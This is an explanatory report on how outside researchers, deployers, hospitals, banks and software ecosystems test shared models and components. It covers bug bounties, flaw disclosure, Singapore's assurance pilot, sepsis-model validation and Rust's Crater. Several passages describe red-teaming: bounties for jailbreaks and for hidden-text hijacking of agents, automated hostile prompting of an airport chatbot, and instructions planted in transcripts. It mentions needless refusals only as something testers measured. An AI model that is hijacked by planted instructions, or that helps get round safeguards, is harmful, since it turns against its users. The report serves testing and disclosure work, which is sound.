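This became a bigger obstacle in 2026, when developers and the US government restricted some of the most capable models. In June, within days of Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic restored its suspended models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But the episode showed that outsiders can lose access to a model mid-study, even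 if they have followed every rule.

Outsiders may not reach the model they mean to test, even when it is for sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A researcher who asked about a sensitive subject might therefore have tested the weaker model instead. Such a test would still show what an ordinary user could get, but not what Fable 5 could do if someone bypassed the safeguards.

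These restrictions mostly affect research into dangerous abilities. The pharmacist's questions are unlikely to trigger a safeguard, and she can test whichever public model the scribe firm uses.

### What bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays outsiders and gives them permission to look for particular faults. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That is about twelve a month. These were security holes in OpenAI's products, not errors in a model's ordinary answers, and the figure doesn't show how many reports OpenAI rejected.

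OpenAI (2026) launched a separate safety bounty in March 2026. It pays researchers who report ways to make an AI agent act against its user, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, or ways around account restrictions. An attack that uses hidden text to take control of someone's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular kinds, such as those involving biological weapons.

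OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear, separate fix. The medicine error might meet the first condition but probably not the second, because developers can't easily remove one faulty behavior from a model's weights.

Anthropic pays more for a much narrower kind of fault. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of requests. The jailbreak must get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The top reward was $15,000 in an earlier programme and $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a version of its most advanced public model with the current safeguards.

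Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can say they took part, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Secrecy makes sense for information that could help someone build a weapon. But a participant who suspects that the same jailbreak works on a rival's model would apparently need permission to warn the rival. In its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations.

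| Where to report | What it accepts | Would it take the medicine error? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Misuse of agents, leaks, evasion of account limits, some other harms | Possibly, but probably without payment |
| Anthropic's security bounty | Faults in infrastructure and code | No |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | No |
| Anthropic's email address for model problems | Safety issues, jailbreaks and similar concerns | Probably, with no stated reward |

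The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta's bounties also cover factors in catastrophic risk. Bounties therefore mostly encourage outsiders to look for attacks and catastrophic risks, and offer little to someone who finds a common but undramatic error.

Public contests can give many more people permission to test for a short time. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a large public event. Harrington and Vermeulen report that participants could send many prompts without being banned for inappropriate ones. This was effectively a technical safe harbour for the length of the event. To prevent abuse, the organisers provided secure laptops and a process for disclosing faults.

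### Reporting faults that are not security holes

In software security, people who find a fault usually tell the maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing. A public catalogue then lists the vulnerability, using standard product names so that organisations can check whether they are affected. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that AI needs its own version of this system. The existing catalogue covers weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, but a wrong medicine in an AI-written note can harm a patient without any attacker.

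They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. This definition is broad enough to include the medicine error, but everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so the person reporting a flaw usually has to show a pattern. Suppose the developer's documents give an error rate of 1 in 1,000 notes, and the pharmacist finds six errors in 2,000. At the documented rate, she should have expected two, and the probability of six or more would be under 2%. If the developer had published no rate, it could reply that six errors were normal.

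Cattell and colleagues therefore propose that developers expand their model cards (the documents that describe a model) to state in detail each model's purpose and limits. An automated process would try to reproduce each reported flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

A developer could try to avoid reports by describing the model's purpose narrowly, even if people commonly use it for something else, as clinicians did with Whisper. Cattell and colleagues deal with this by expanding the official scope to include common uses the developer did not foresee.

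Reproducing a flaw is harder if the developer runs the model on its own servers. Customers often can't tell which version they are using, and the flaw may no longer appear once the developer changes the model. The panel might need access to old versions to judge a report fairly. Anthropic provides access to some retired models in special cases.

Reports of a fault in the base model also have to reach people other than the developer. Cattell and colleagues propose a public catalogue of AI flaws, like the one for software flaws. If the pharmacist's report led to an entry naming the model and version, the scribe firm could find it, warn its hospitals and add a check for stopped medicines. Other developers could run her tests on their own models, which would be worthwhile because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

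This would work only if deployers knew which model their products used, and many hospitals may not. AI also lacks an equivalent of software's standard product names and an agreed way to classify flaws. For now, the pharmacist would have to contact each developer herself and hope they passed on the warning.

How long a researcher should wait before publishing depends on the fault. Early publicity about a jailbreak could help an attacker, but publicity about a model's error about a medicine would mainly help doctors and patients. Longpre and colleagues' usual limit of 90 days may therefore be too long for some faults. In its security policy, Anthropic asks researchers to tell nobody until it gives written confirmation, and sets no deadline for giving it.

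### What outsiders add to the public record

Unaffiliated researchers publish a great deal despite these obstacles. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers issued at model release with 248 sources published later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who tested rivals' models as well as their own.

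The researchers scored the sources on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant the source reported no evaluation, and 3 meant it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

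Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had also declined. Meta described its bias tests well when it released its early Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely with its latest. An interviewee from a commercial developer said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

The difference in scores probably exaggerates the outsiders' advantage. Reuel and colleagues found outside papers by searching for each subject, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it tested for bias, but they included developers' release reports even if these did not mention bias. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, so a careless test can score well if it is described in detail. The study shows that outsiders tell the public much more about these subjects, but developers may have found the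 same problems and not published them.

On some subjects, outsiders can do little without the developer's help. They can't measure the electricity used in training unless the developer says how much computing power it used and where. Only 8% of developers' release reports discussed the working conditions of data workers and moderators, and outsiders published very little on this either. Outsiders tested American models most, followed by Chinese ones, probably because these are the most popular. A hospital that uses a less popular model may find that hardly anyone has tested it independently.

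## Surveys and pilots: what deployers test

If nobody else has tested a hospital's model, the hospital can test it itself. Most evidence on how often deployers do this is self-reported.

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied programmers who build software on models that others trained. (This is not the Gao who compared hosts of Llama models.) They analysed 16 interviews of about an hour each and surveyed 86 people. They then sorted 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, by the concerns the interviewees had raised.

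The researchers contacted 667 Hugging Face users; 17 booked an interview and 13 turned up. Another five interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts, and two of the 18 interviews produced nothing useful. People who spend an hour discussing AI safety probably care about it more than those who ignore the invitation, so the results may make deployers look better than they are. The survey respondents came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. Only about 9% of them described a system whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage, so the survey provides little evidence about hospitals.

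### What deployers worry about and what they do

The respondents said they took safety seriously. The table compares their rating of each concern with the share of incidents that involved it. One incident can involve several concerns.

| Concern | Respondents who rated it very or extremely important | Share of the 874 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in the data used to train the original model | 96% | 0.5% |
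| Unreliable behaviour | 87% | 50.3% |
| Malicious use | 87% | 27.7% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 81% | 30.9% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 78% | 32.4% |

Faults in training data may be common despite their tiny share, because the database relies largely on news coverage, and a reporter who describes a bad output usually can't trace it to the data. Many of the incidents also involve systems such as self-driving cars, so they are a poor guide to faults in shared language models.

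The interviewees' habits were less thorough than the survey ratings suggest. Only five of the 16 mentioned looking up safety information about a model, and three mentioned examining the contents of datasets. Eight said they relied on model suppliers to follow good practice. Fourteen tested the model's safety in some way, but some just tried a small sample of questions and read the answers, while others combined automatic scoring with human review. These figures count only what people mentioned in the interviews, so some may have done more.

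In the survey, 16% of respondents said they never tested for problems in a model's behaviour or did so only when necessary. Collecting users' feedback on safety was the least common of the eight practices covered, and about 13% never did it. This is worrying because users' complaints revealed many of the faults at Anthropic and OpenAI. All these answers are self-reported, and nobody checked them against the software.

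Missing documentation and a shortage of staff were the two highest-rated difficulties. Interviewees complained that records of safety tests for models and datasets were incomplete or absent. One said that public benchmarks often did not match the project's tasks and subjects. Another said that no measure existed for deciding whether a model was safe enough. A small firm may therefore trust the developer because it has neither the developer's test results nor the staff to run its own tests, as well as to save money.

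When the interviewees found a problem, they rewrote the prompt, improved their own training data, added a filter or switched to another model. Gao and colleagues asked what people would do after identifying a safety concern in deployment. They grouped the answers about practice into 15 categories, none of which is reporting the fault to the model's developer. Some interviewees may have done so, but evidently they did not mention it often enough to form a category.

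### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot shows deployers' testing in more detail, because outside firms ran the tests and the organisers published the methods. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the pilot in February 2025. By May, 17 deployers and 16 testing firms had joined, about half from Singapore and the rest from eight other jurisdictions.

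AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) sets out the conditions for taking part in the pilot. The application had to use at least one large language model or a model that also handles images or sound. It had to be in use or being prepared for use, not just an experiment. A separate organisation had to carry out technical tests, not a review of paperwork, and test the whole application, "not just the underlying foundation model".

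The organisers insisted on the last condition because they thought most work on AI testing dealt with model safety and too little with the reliability of finished products. An application has more parts that can fail than a model does, and its users may tolerate fewer errors. Resaro, one of the testing firms, supports this view in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, which found that the same language model could pass or fail tests for invented facts, depending on the structure of the prompt and the subject. A developer's passing result would therefore not have been enough to show whether either system would invent facts.

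Each deployer chose which risks mattered most, and 15 of the 17 gave priority to inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers. Nine were concerned about breaking rules specific to their use, and nine about unsafe content. Standard Chartered, for example, worried that its tool for drafting wealth managers' emails to clients might break the rules on investment advice. Its tester, PwC, measured how often the drafts invented or contradicted facts, and how similar they were when the tool received the same input twice.

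Most testers ran only a few hundred cases because choosing the risks and methods took much of the time. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on the work over two to four weeks. If a fault appears in 1 of every 500 replies, 300 random cases give a 45% chance of seeing it.

In a guest article in the report, a founder of Guardrails AI, another of the testing firms, writes that catching a failure that occurs in 0.01% of cases, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts. This is too low. If the prompts are random, 10,000 give only a 63% chance of catching the failure, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. The higher number strengthens the article's conclusion that testers should search for likely failures instead of relying on brute force.

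### A hospital, an airport and a health service

Changi General Hospital had an application that read colonoscopy and tissue-sample reports, extracted eight facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommended when the patient should return. It ran on a fine-tuned version of Claude. The hospital already scored the application's summaries with a common open-source measure, but doubted whether the score matched an expert's judgement. A general measure may weight every fact equally, even though a wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary useless.

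AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe tested a system using reports from about 100 past cases, for which medical experts had supplied the right answers. One test compared the eight facts the system extracted with the experts' facts, and another compared its recommendations with theirs. SoftServe also wrote the medical guidelines as an ordinary computer program to check whether a recommendation followed from the facts.

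Some recommendations were right even though one of the facts behind them was wrong, because different findings can lead to the same advice. A tester who looked only at the final recommendation would have missed those errors. In a few other cases, the program lacked a rule for an unusual patient. Extracting the facts one at a time appeared significantly more accurate than asking for all eight at once, although the published account is unclear about how SoftServe scored that comparison.

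The hospital and SoftServe teams needed about 30 hours. They kept the error rates confidential and acknowledged that 100 cases could not cover the variety of real reports. Even if the application had made no mistakes in 100 cases, its true error rate could have been around 3%.

If the model loses accuracy when it extracts eight facts at once, the cause may be in its weights, and a legal or financial application might have the same problem. But the hospital could deal with the problem by changing its own prompt, without finding out whether the model was the cause.

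The tests of AskMax, the chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport, were much larger. PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including violence, illegal activity and misinformation. An automated tool revised its prompts in response to the chatbot's replies, and a language model scored each reply from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, detailed harmful help. PRISM Eval reported how many steps it took on average to get a bad reply. There is no accepted standard for how many steps are enough, so the airport had to judge the result by its own expectations.

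Guardrails AI tested the same chatbot with ordinary questions. It simulated about 100 conversations on each topic and looked for invented facts, offensive language and needless refusals. To find invented facts, it split each reply into claims and checked them against the airport's information. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) reports that recurring patterns in the first results led the testers to change their priorities halfway through, but doesn't describe those patterns.

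PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with language models on their own, a step towards separating the model's faults from the application's. But AskMax has filters before and after its language model and draws on a store of documents, so a difference in scores could come from any of these. The testers acknowledged this limitation.

Tests of a public health assistant in Singapore illustrate how a single score can conceal serious failures. The assistant, run by the national health technology agency, Synapxe, answers questions from the content of a government health website. AIDX tested it with about 500 benchmark cases and 700 synthetic ones, and rated replies from 1, full compliance with an inappropriate request, to 5, a refusal that steers the user to something safe. AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) warns that an overall score of 4.9 could still conceal critical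 risks. A simple average of 4.9 over 500 replies could include 12 rated 1, such as instructions for getting drunk quickly, if all the others were rated 5.

### Lessons, and what the developers heard

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or making suitable test data. Public benchmarks helped little except with general risks such as offensive content, and few deployers had enough historical records. Most testers used both human reviewers and language models to grade the answers. PwC warned that a model judge from the same family as the application's model might be biased, though it had not seen this happen in its own work. The organisers' main advice was to choose tests for the particular use, expect to create the data, inspect the steps inside the application, calibrate model judges against human reviewers, and involve subject experts throughout.

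Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a finding went back to a model's developer. The scheme paired deployers with testers and did not include developers. The organisers did not ask to see the results, so they could not have passed them on. An earlier Singaporean scheme, IMDA's *Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox*, was better designed in this respect, because each case was meant to involve, where possible, a model developer as well as a deployer and a third-party tester.

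Other deployers would also struggle to use the findings, because the accounts of AskMax and the health assistant don't name the language model. A company that read about a weakness in either product would not know whether its own had the same weakness. Confidentiality probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, which had little to gain from publishing their error rates. But this secrecy makes the pilot much better evidence of how deployers test than of what they find.

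The participants were also volunteers. Testing firms could demonstrate their methods to potential customers, and deployers could show that they took care. A company that suspected its product was bad had good reason not to take part.

### The successor scheme

AI Verify Foundation made the scheme permanent in July 2025. Its *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) keeps most of the pilot's rules, including the focus on applications and the confidentiality of results. Participants must publish limited details of their methods. Regulators may observe unless a participant objects. The organisers planned to pay part of some deployers' testing fees, but even with this subsidy, a deployer would not have to tell anyone about a fault it found in the base model.

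By May 2026, the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). This total appears to include the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026.

Two of the newer cases show how hard it is to trace a fault from outside. ST Engineering, a defence and technology group, asked AIDX to test AGILTrust, which predicts how people may react to news and misinformation. AIDX hid hostile instructions inside invented news transcripts and compared two sets of guardrails (filters that block unwanted inputs or outputs). The application sometimes refused to answer or returned an empty analysis. AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust* reports that AIDX could not always tell whether the model, the application or the guardrail was responsible,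 because it had only black-box access. The two companies spent a combined 47 working days on the project.

The other case is a voicebot that plays a patient so that medical students at Nanyang Technological University can practise taking a history. Knovel Engineering asked it the same 29 clinical questions in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice. The tone did not change how the "patient" behaved. Knovel repeated the test in Chinese to see whether the limitation came from the model or from one language. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* concludes that designers must build in sensitivity to tone, because it does not arise from language models alone. A simpler explanation may be that the application converts speech to text before the model receives it, which would remove the tone.

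The university changed the voicebot after the first tests, and Knovel tested it again. The new version was better at resisting attempts to override its instructions, but the updates had made its handling of two languages unstable. This is one of the few public cases in which a deployer acted on an outside tester's findings and the tester checked the repair. It also shows why testers need to check a repaired system for new problems as well as repeat the test it failed.

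Resaro tested a legal research tool for the Singapore Academy of Law. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* points out that a newer judgment can supersede an older one, and that a small change in a question can change the correct answer. A general test set would therefore miss errors that a lawyer would spot at once and might mark some correct answers wrong.

Participants in the pilot had asked for common standards, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*). IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* now offers voluntary guidance on five common risks, and in May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit testing firms. Accreditation should help a hospital choose a competent tester, but it won't help the hospital learn whether another deployer has already found the same fault.

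### What hospitals found in an older model

Hospitals provide better numbers because they can compare a prediction with what later happened to the patient. The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, offered it to hospitals across the United States. The model was a shared component, as foundation models are, although it was a conventional statistical model that calculated a risk score from a patient's record.

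Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but they measured 0.63 in Michigan.

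At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

The researchers could test the model without its code because they had its scores and, more importantly, the patients' records. The study shows that Epic's figure was a poor guide to how the model performed at this hospital. It doesn't prove that Epic had tested carelessly, because some of the difference may come from how each side defined sepsis and when it counted a prediction as early enough. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. The deployer's published test probably helped change a shared product in this case.

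Many hospitals don't make such checks. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% used predictive models, most often from the supplier of their patient-record software. Of those, 61% said they had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to make these checks. A "yes" could mean a study like Michigan's or a brief look at a few dozen patients.

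Language models are harder to check in this way because no later outcome proves a note right or wrong, so someone has to read it. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tortus, which makes an AI scribe, doctors checked 12,999 sentences in notes that a language model had written from consultations. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences, and the notes left out 3.45% of what the consultations contained. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of including at least one invention.

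The company tried different prompts and ways of dividing up the task, some of which greatly reduced the serious errors. The figures come from a company with a product to sell, but its method is what a careful scribe firm should use. As at Changi General Hospital, the changes were to the application, so another company using the same language model would have to discover the problem for itself.

### How banks check what they buy

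Banks have long had to test models that they did not build, such as formulas that predict which borrowers will default. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, US bank supervisors said a bank should ask the vendor for evidence of how it had developed and tested the model, and for a clear account of the model's limits. The bank should then have people who had not chosen or built the model validate the bank's own use of it, and should keep comparing the model's predictions with the bank's own results.

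The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The regulator expects these banks to check that a vendor's model was validated to the same standards as their own models, and that the vendor's data and assumptions suit their customers.

The American guidance called for banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when a vendor refused to reveal its code or data. In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes one input at a time and checks that the output changes as it should. For instance, a credit score should not rise when the only change is a missed payment. In benchmarking, the bank compares the vendor's model with another model or with a simple method of its own. The bank can also limit how it uses the vendor's model, or decline to buy it.

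Both methods need only black-box access, so a scribe firm could use them too. It could add the sentence "I stopped taking warfarin in March" to a transcript and check whether the list of current medicines changes. Benchmarking against another language model is less reassuring, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A bank also learns within a few years which borrowers defaulted, but nobody may ever learn that a summary of a customer's complaint left something out.

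Bank validation also shows only whether a model suits one bank's purpose. If the model fails, the bank can reject it or work around the problem without knowing the cause. A large bank may be able to require the vendor by contract to explain the failure, but a small scribe firm that accepts a developer's standard terms usually can't.

### What EU law gives a downstream provider

The EU's AI Act gives companies that build on a general-purpose model some of this leverage. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of new general-purpose models to give companies that intend to build them into their own AI systems documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to meet their own legal duties. Developers can still protect their trade secrets. Free and open-source models are exempt unless the EU classes them as posing systemic risk.

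An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the rules on acceptable use, the form and maximum size of its inputs, and, where applicable, the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include the developer's test results. The scribe firm might therefore learn the maximum transcript length but not how often the model confuses past and present medicines, unless the developer treats that as one of the limitations it has to explain. This leaves much of the gap that Gao's interviewees complained about.

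Article 89 gives a downstream provider the right to complain to the EU's AI Office about the model's developer. The complaint must give reasons, describe the facts and identify the provisions that the developer has allegedly broken. The hospital, as a deployer, does not have this right, but it can complain to a national authority.

The right to complain covers only breaches of the Act, so the scribe firm can't complain merely because the model lists stopped medicines as current. It could argue that the developer failed to document a limitation, but its case would be much stronger if it could show that the developer knew about it.

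## Comparison with software: how a shared component is tested by those who depend on it

A shared software library is ready-made code that other programs use, for instance to read dates or encrypt messages. A programmer who finds a fault in a library can often send its developers a short program that reproduces it. Some software projects also check for faults before they release a new version of a shared component, by running the tests of the programs that depend on it.

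A library is also tested through the programs that depend on it, because its authors can't foresee every way people will use it. Nesbitt (2026), in *Downstream testing*, describes programs that search the wording of an error message or rely on results arriving in an order nobody promised. Programmers call this Hyrum's law: once a component has enough users, somebody depends on each thing it does, whatever its documentation says. In *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023), researchers updated the outdated libraries in a collection of 18,415 Java packages, and 11.58% of the updates broke the package that used the library. According to Nesbitt, nearly half of the breaking changes came in versions numbered as compatible.

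### Crater, step by step

Every Rust program depends on the language's compiler and standard library. To see what a change to either would break, the Rust team uses a tool called Crater. It builds almost every public Rust package, or "crate", with two versions of the compiler, usually the current release and a proposed one, and runs the crate's own tests with each. If a crate works with the old version and fails with the new one, Crater lists it as a regression.

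People then sort the failures. The Rust project's *Triaging Crater Runs* explains that a crate that no longer compiles usually points to a real problem, while most test failures are spurious. For example, a test might need a network connection or sometimes fail by chance. Whoever sorts the failures groups the real ones by cause, files one report for each group and alerts the person who made the change, if known.

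A full Crater run takes five or six days on average, according to the Rust project's *Crater* guide, although one run in April 2026 took about 56 hours. Crater tests only on Linux and on one type of processor, so it misses faults that appear only on Windows. It also can't test code that companies keep private.

Crater tests even very small projects. In *My randline project is tested by Crater*, the programmer alexwlchan describes a warning from the Rust team that a future version of Rust's build tool would break a personal project. Crater can test so many strangers' programs because nearly all of them use the same two commands to build and test, a convention Python lacks.

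A change to how Rust converts numbers shows how the team can use the results. Rust lets a programmer leave out a number's type if only one type would fit. When the team added a conversion from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, two types fitted where only one had before, and some existing programs stopped compiling. The team withdrew the change. In *Auto merge of #139087*, beetrees counted 42 crates and 52 other code repositories that the change had broken directly. Nesbitt gives a much higher figure of 3,143 out of 650,587 crates, which probably includes unrelated failures and crates that failed only because of something they depended on. The developer then redesigned the change so that the compiler would choose the 32-bit type in such cases, and a new Crater run found no genuine failures.

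But a developer can also see the failures and release the update anyway. In 2024, Rust 1.80 broke older versions of a popular package called time, and more than 5,000 packages in all, as DevClass' *Rust 1.80.0 breaks existing code such as time crate* reports. The Rust team knew about the problem before the release but accepted it because nearly all the failures came from that one package, which already had a corrected version. The team underestimated how much work the update would be for everyone else, and the release notes didn't mention the problem.

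According to the minutes of the Rust project's *Libs-API Meeting 2024-08-20* (2024), part of the problem was that nobody had run Crater on the change when it was proposed. The team had left that to the general run on the beta version, when time was short and it was tempting to accept the damage. The team decided not to reverse the change, but agreed to run Crater earlier in future and to announce expected breakage properly.

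### When a dependent can hold up a release

Some other systems give the dependents' tests more power. The table compares five of them.

| System | When the tests run | What happens if a dependent's test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Crater (Rust) | On request for a risky change, and before a release | The Rust team decides what to do |
| CRAN (packages for R, a language for statistics) | When an author submits a new version | CRAN holds the new version until the author fixes or explains the failure |
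| autopkgtest (Debian, a version of Linux) | Before a package moves from Debian's "unstable" collection to "testing" | Debian blocks or delays the move |
| CITGM (Node.js, which runs JavaScript) | Before a new version of Node.js | The Node.js team learns which of about 80 popular packages broke |
| Cockpit (a Fedora project) | While the author is still working on the change | The author sees the failure beside the proposed change |

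CRAN expects authors to run their dependents' tests before submitting an update, and then runs them again. In *If all the world were a monorepo*, the engineer jtibs recalls submitting version 2.0 of a package that had passed all its own tests. CRAN refused it because a test in someone else's package had failed, and asked whether jtibs had warned that package's maintainers. The delay lasted only a day or two because the two packages shared a contributor. Another author, whose package was more popular, had to coordinate with at least 150 dependents for one release. CRAN's rule slows updates and makes authors more reluctant to fix awkward designs, but researchers who use R can update everything at once and seldom have to think about it.

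A failing test does not show who made the mistake. Debian's *Solutions to common policy decisions* notes that the new version may contain a bug, but the test may also be wrong, or may rely on an old bug that the new version has fixed. One maintainer knows what changed and the other knows what the test was checking, so Debian asks them to work it out together. If they can't agree, Debian suggests that they find a neutral third person.

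The effort a fix takes also depends on when the author learns of the failure. Nesbitt argues that an author who hears of it while still writing the change may need only a few minutes to reconsider the change. An author who hears three weeks after release has to recall the details, learn how the other program works, prepare another version and hope people install it.

### How many breaking changes the tests catch

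In *Using Others' Tests to Identify Breaking Updates*, Mujahid, Abdalkareem and colleagues (2020) measured how well the method works for JavaScript packages. They looked for projects that had updated a package and then gone back to the earlier version, a sign that the update had caused trouble. From these cases they randomly picked ten troublesome versions of well-known packages.

For each of the ten troublesome versions, researchers collected other projects that used the earlier version and ran those projects' tests. They discarded every project whose tests already failed, installed the troublesome version in the rest and ran the tests again. This exposed six of the ten.

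Of the 314 dependent projects with usable tests, only 13 failed after the update. For the package Request, 2 of 83 failed. A random sample of 10 of those 83 projects would have had a 23% chance of including at least one of the two failures, and a sample of 40 would have had a 73% chance. A developer who consults only a few large customers could therefore easily miss a change that breaks other people's products.

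Two of the four missed versions belonged to packages that had almost no dependents with usable tests. The third belonged to jQuery, which had 42, but their tests didn't run any of jQuery's code. The fourth failed only with an older form of JavaScript, which the researchers had not installed. The experiment can't show how often the method raises false alarms, because all ten versions were known to have caused trouble.

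Dependents' tests miss many library faults, partly because people write them to check their own programs. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) cites an analysis of 262 Java projects whose tests detected only 47% of the faults in libraries the projects used directly. It proposes recording a program's calls to a library and the results, then comparing those results with what the new version returns. *BreakGuard* (2026) uses a language model to write a test for each place where a program calls a library. Running every dependent's tests takes a lot of computing. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of the field, reports that some researchers therefore use a change as a search query to find the programs whose tests are most likely to detect it.

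### Do enough eyes make all bugs shallow?

Dependents' tests catch changes that break something. They are less useful for finding faults that have been in a component all along, which someone has to look for. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

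Bug bounties offer some evidence for it. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, studied the rewards that 35 programmes had paid through HackerOne. The number of bugs B grew with the number of researchers h roughly as

B ∝ h<sup>1.10</sup>

so a programme with ten times as many researchers had about 12.6 times as many finds. Few people found many bugs in any one programme. The researchers take this as support for Brady's theory, described earlier, that each tester is a new environment in which different bugs come to light.

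The exponent is weaker evidence than it looks because the data came from rewards, which apparently leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. If each person counted has found at least one bug, the total will rise about as fast as the number of people. Famous companies may also attract more researchers and have more code for them to search. Still, the figures suggest that newcomers kept finding bugs, which would not have happened if the first few people had found nearly all of them.

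The number of discoveries per week fell roughly as t<sup>−0.4</sup>, where t is the time since a programme's launch. By that formula, week 16 brings about a third as many discoveries as week 1, and week 100 about 16%. The usual testing theory predicts a faster decline of 1/t, which would leave only 1% by week 100. Maillart and colleagues suggest that the decline is slower because researchers arrive gradually and attract others.

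Researchers do better by leaving a bug bounty programme early and moving to another. Later bugs in the same programme pay more, but the chance of finding another one falls faster than the reward rises. By the study's estimates, a researcher's expected payoff for a tenth bug is only about 35% of the payoff for the first. In its simplest statistical model, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. The study therefore recommends that companies spend more on recruiting new researchers than on keeping successful ones, and that they publicise major updates, which bring new code to search.

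Other evidence goes against Linus's law. In *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams studied a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were about 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files that fewer had changed. This suggests that many contributors can introduce faults as well as find them, but it doesn't prove that more people made the code worse. Complicated files need more changes and give more chances for mistakes, and the people who edit a file aren't necessarily checking it for security.

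Heartbleed, a bug in the free encryption library OpenSSL, is the best-known counterexample. A large share of the world's websites used OpenSSL. In 2012, its developers released a version that let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection was alive. The sender stated the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check that the length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive the word plus enough of the server's memory to make up the difference, which might include passwords. Anyone could have read the faulty code, but the bug remained until 2014, when two groups found it independently at about the same time.

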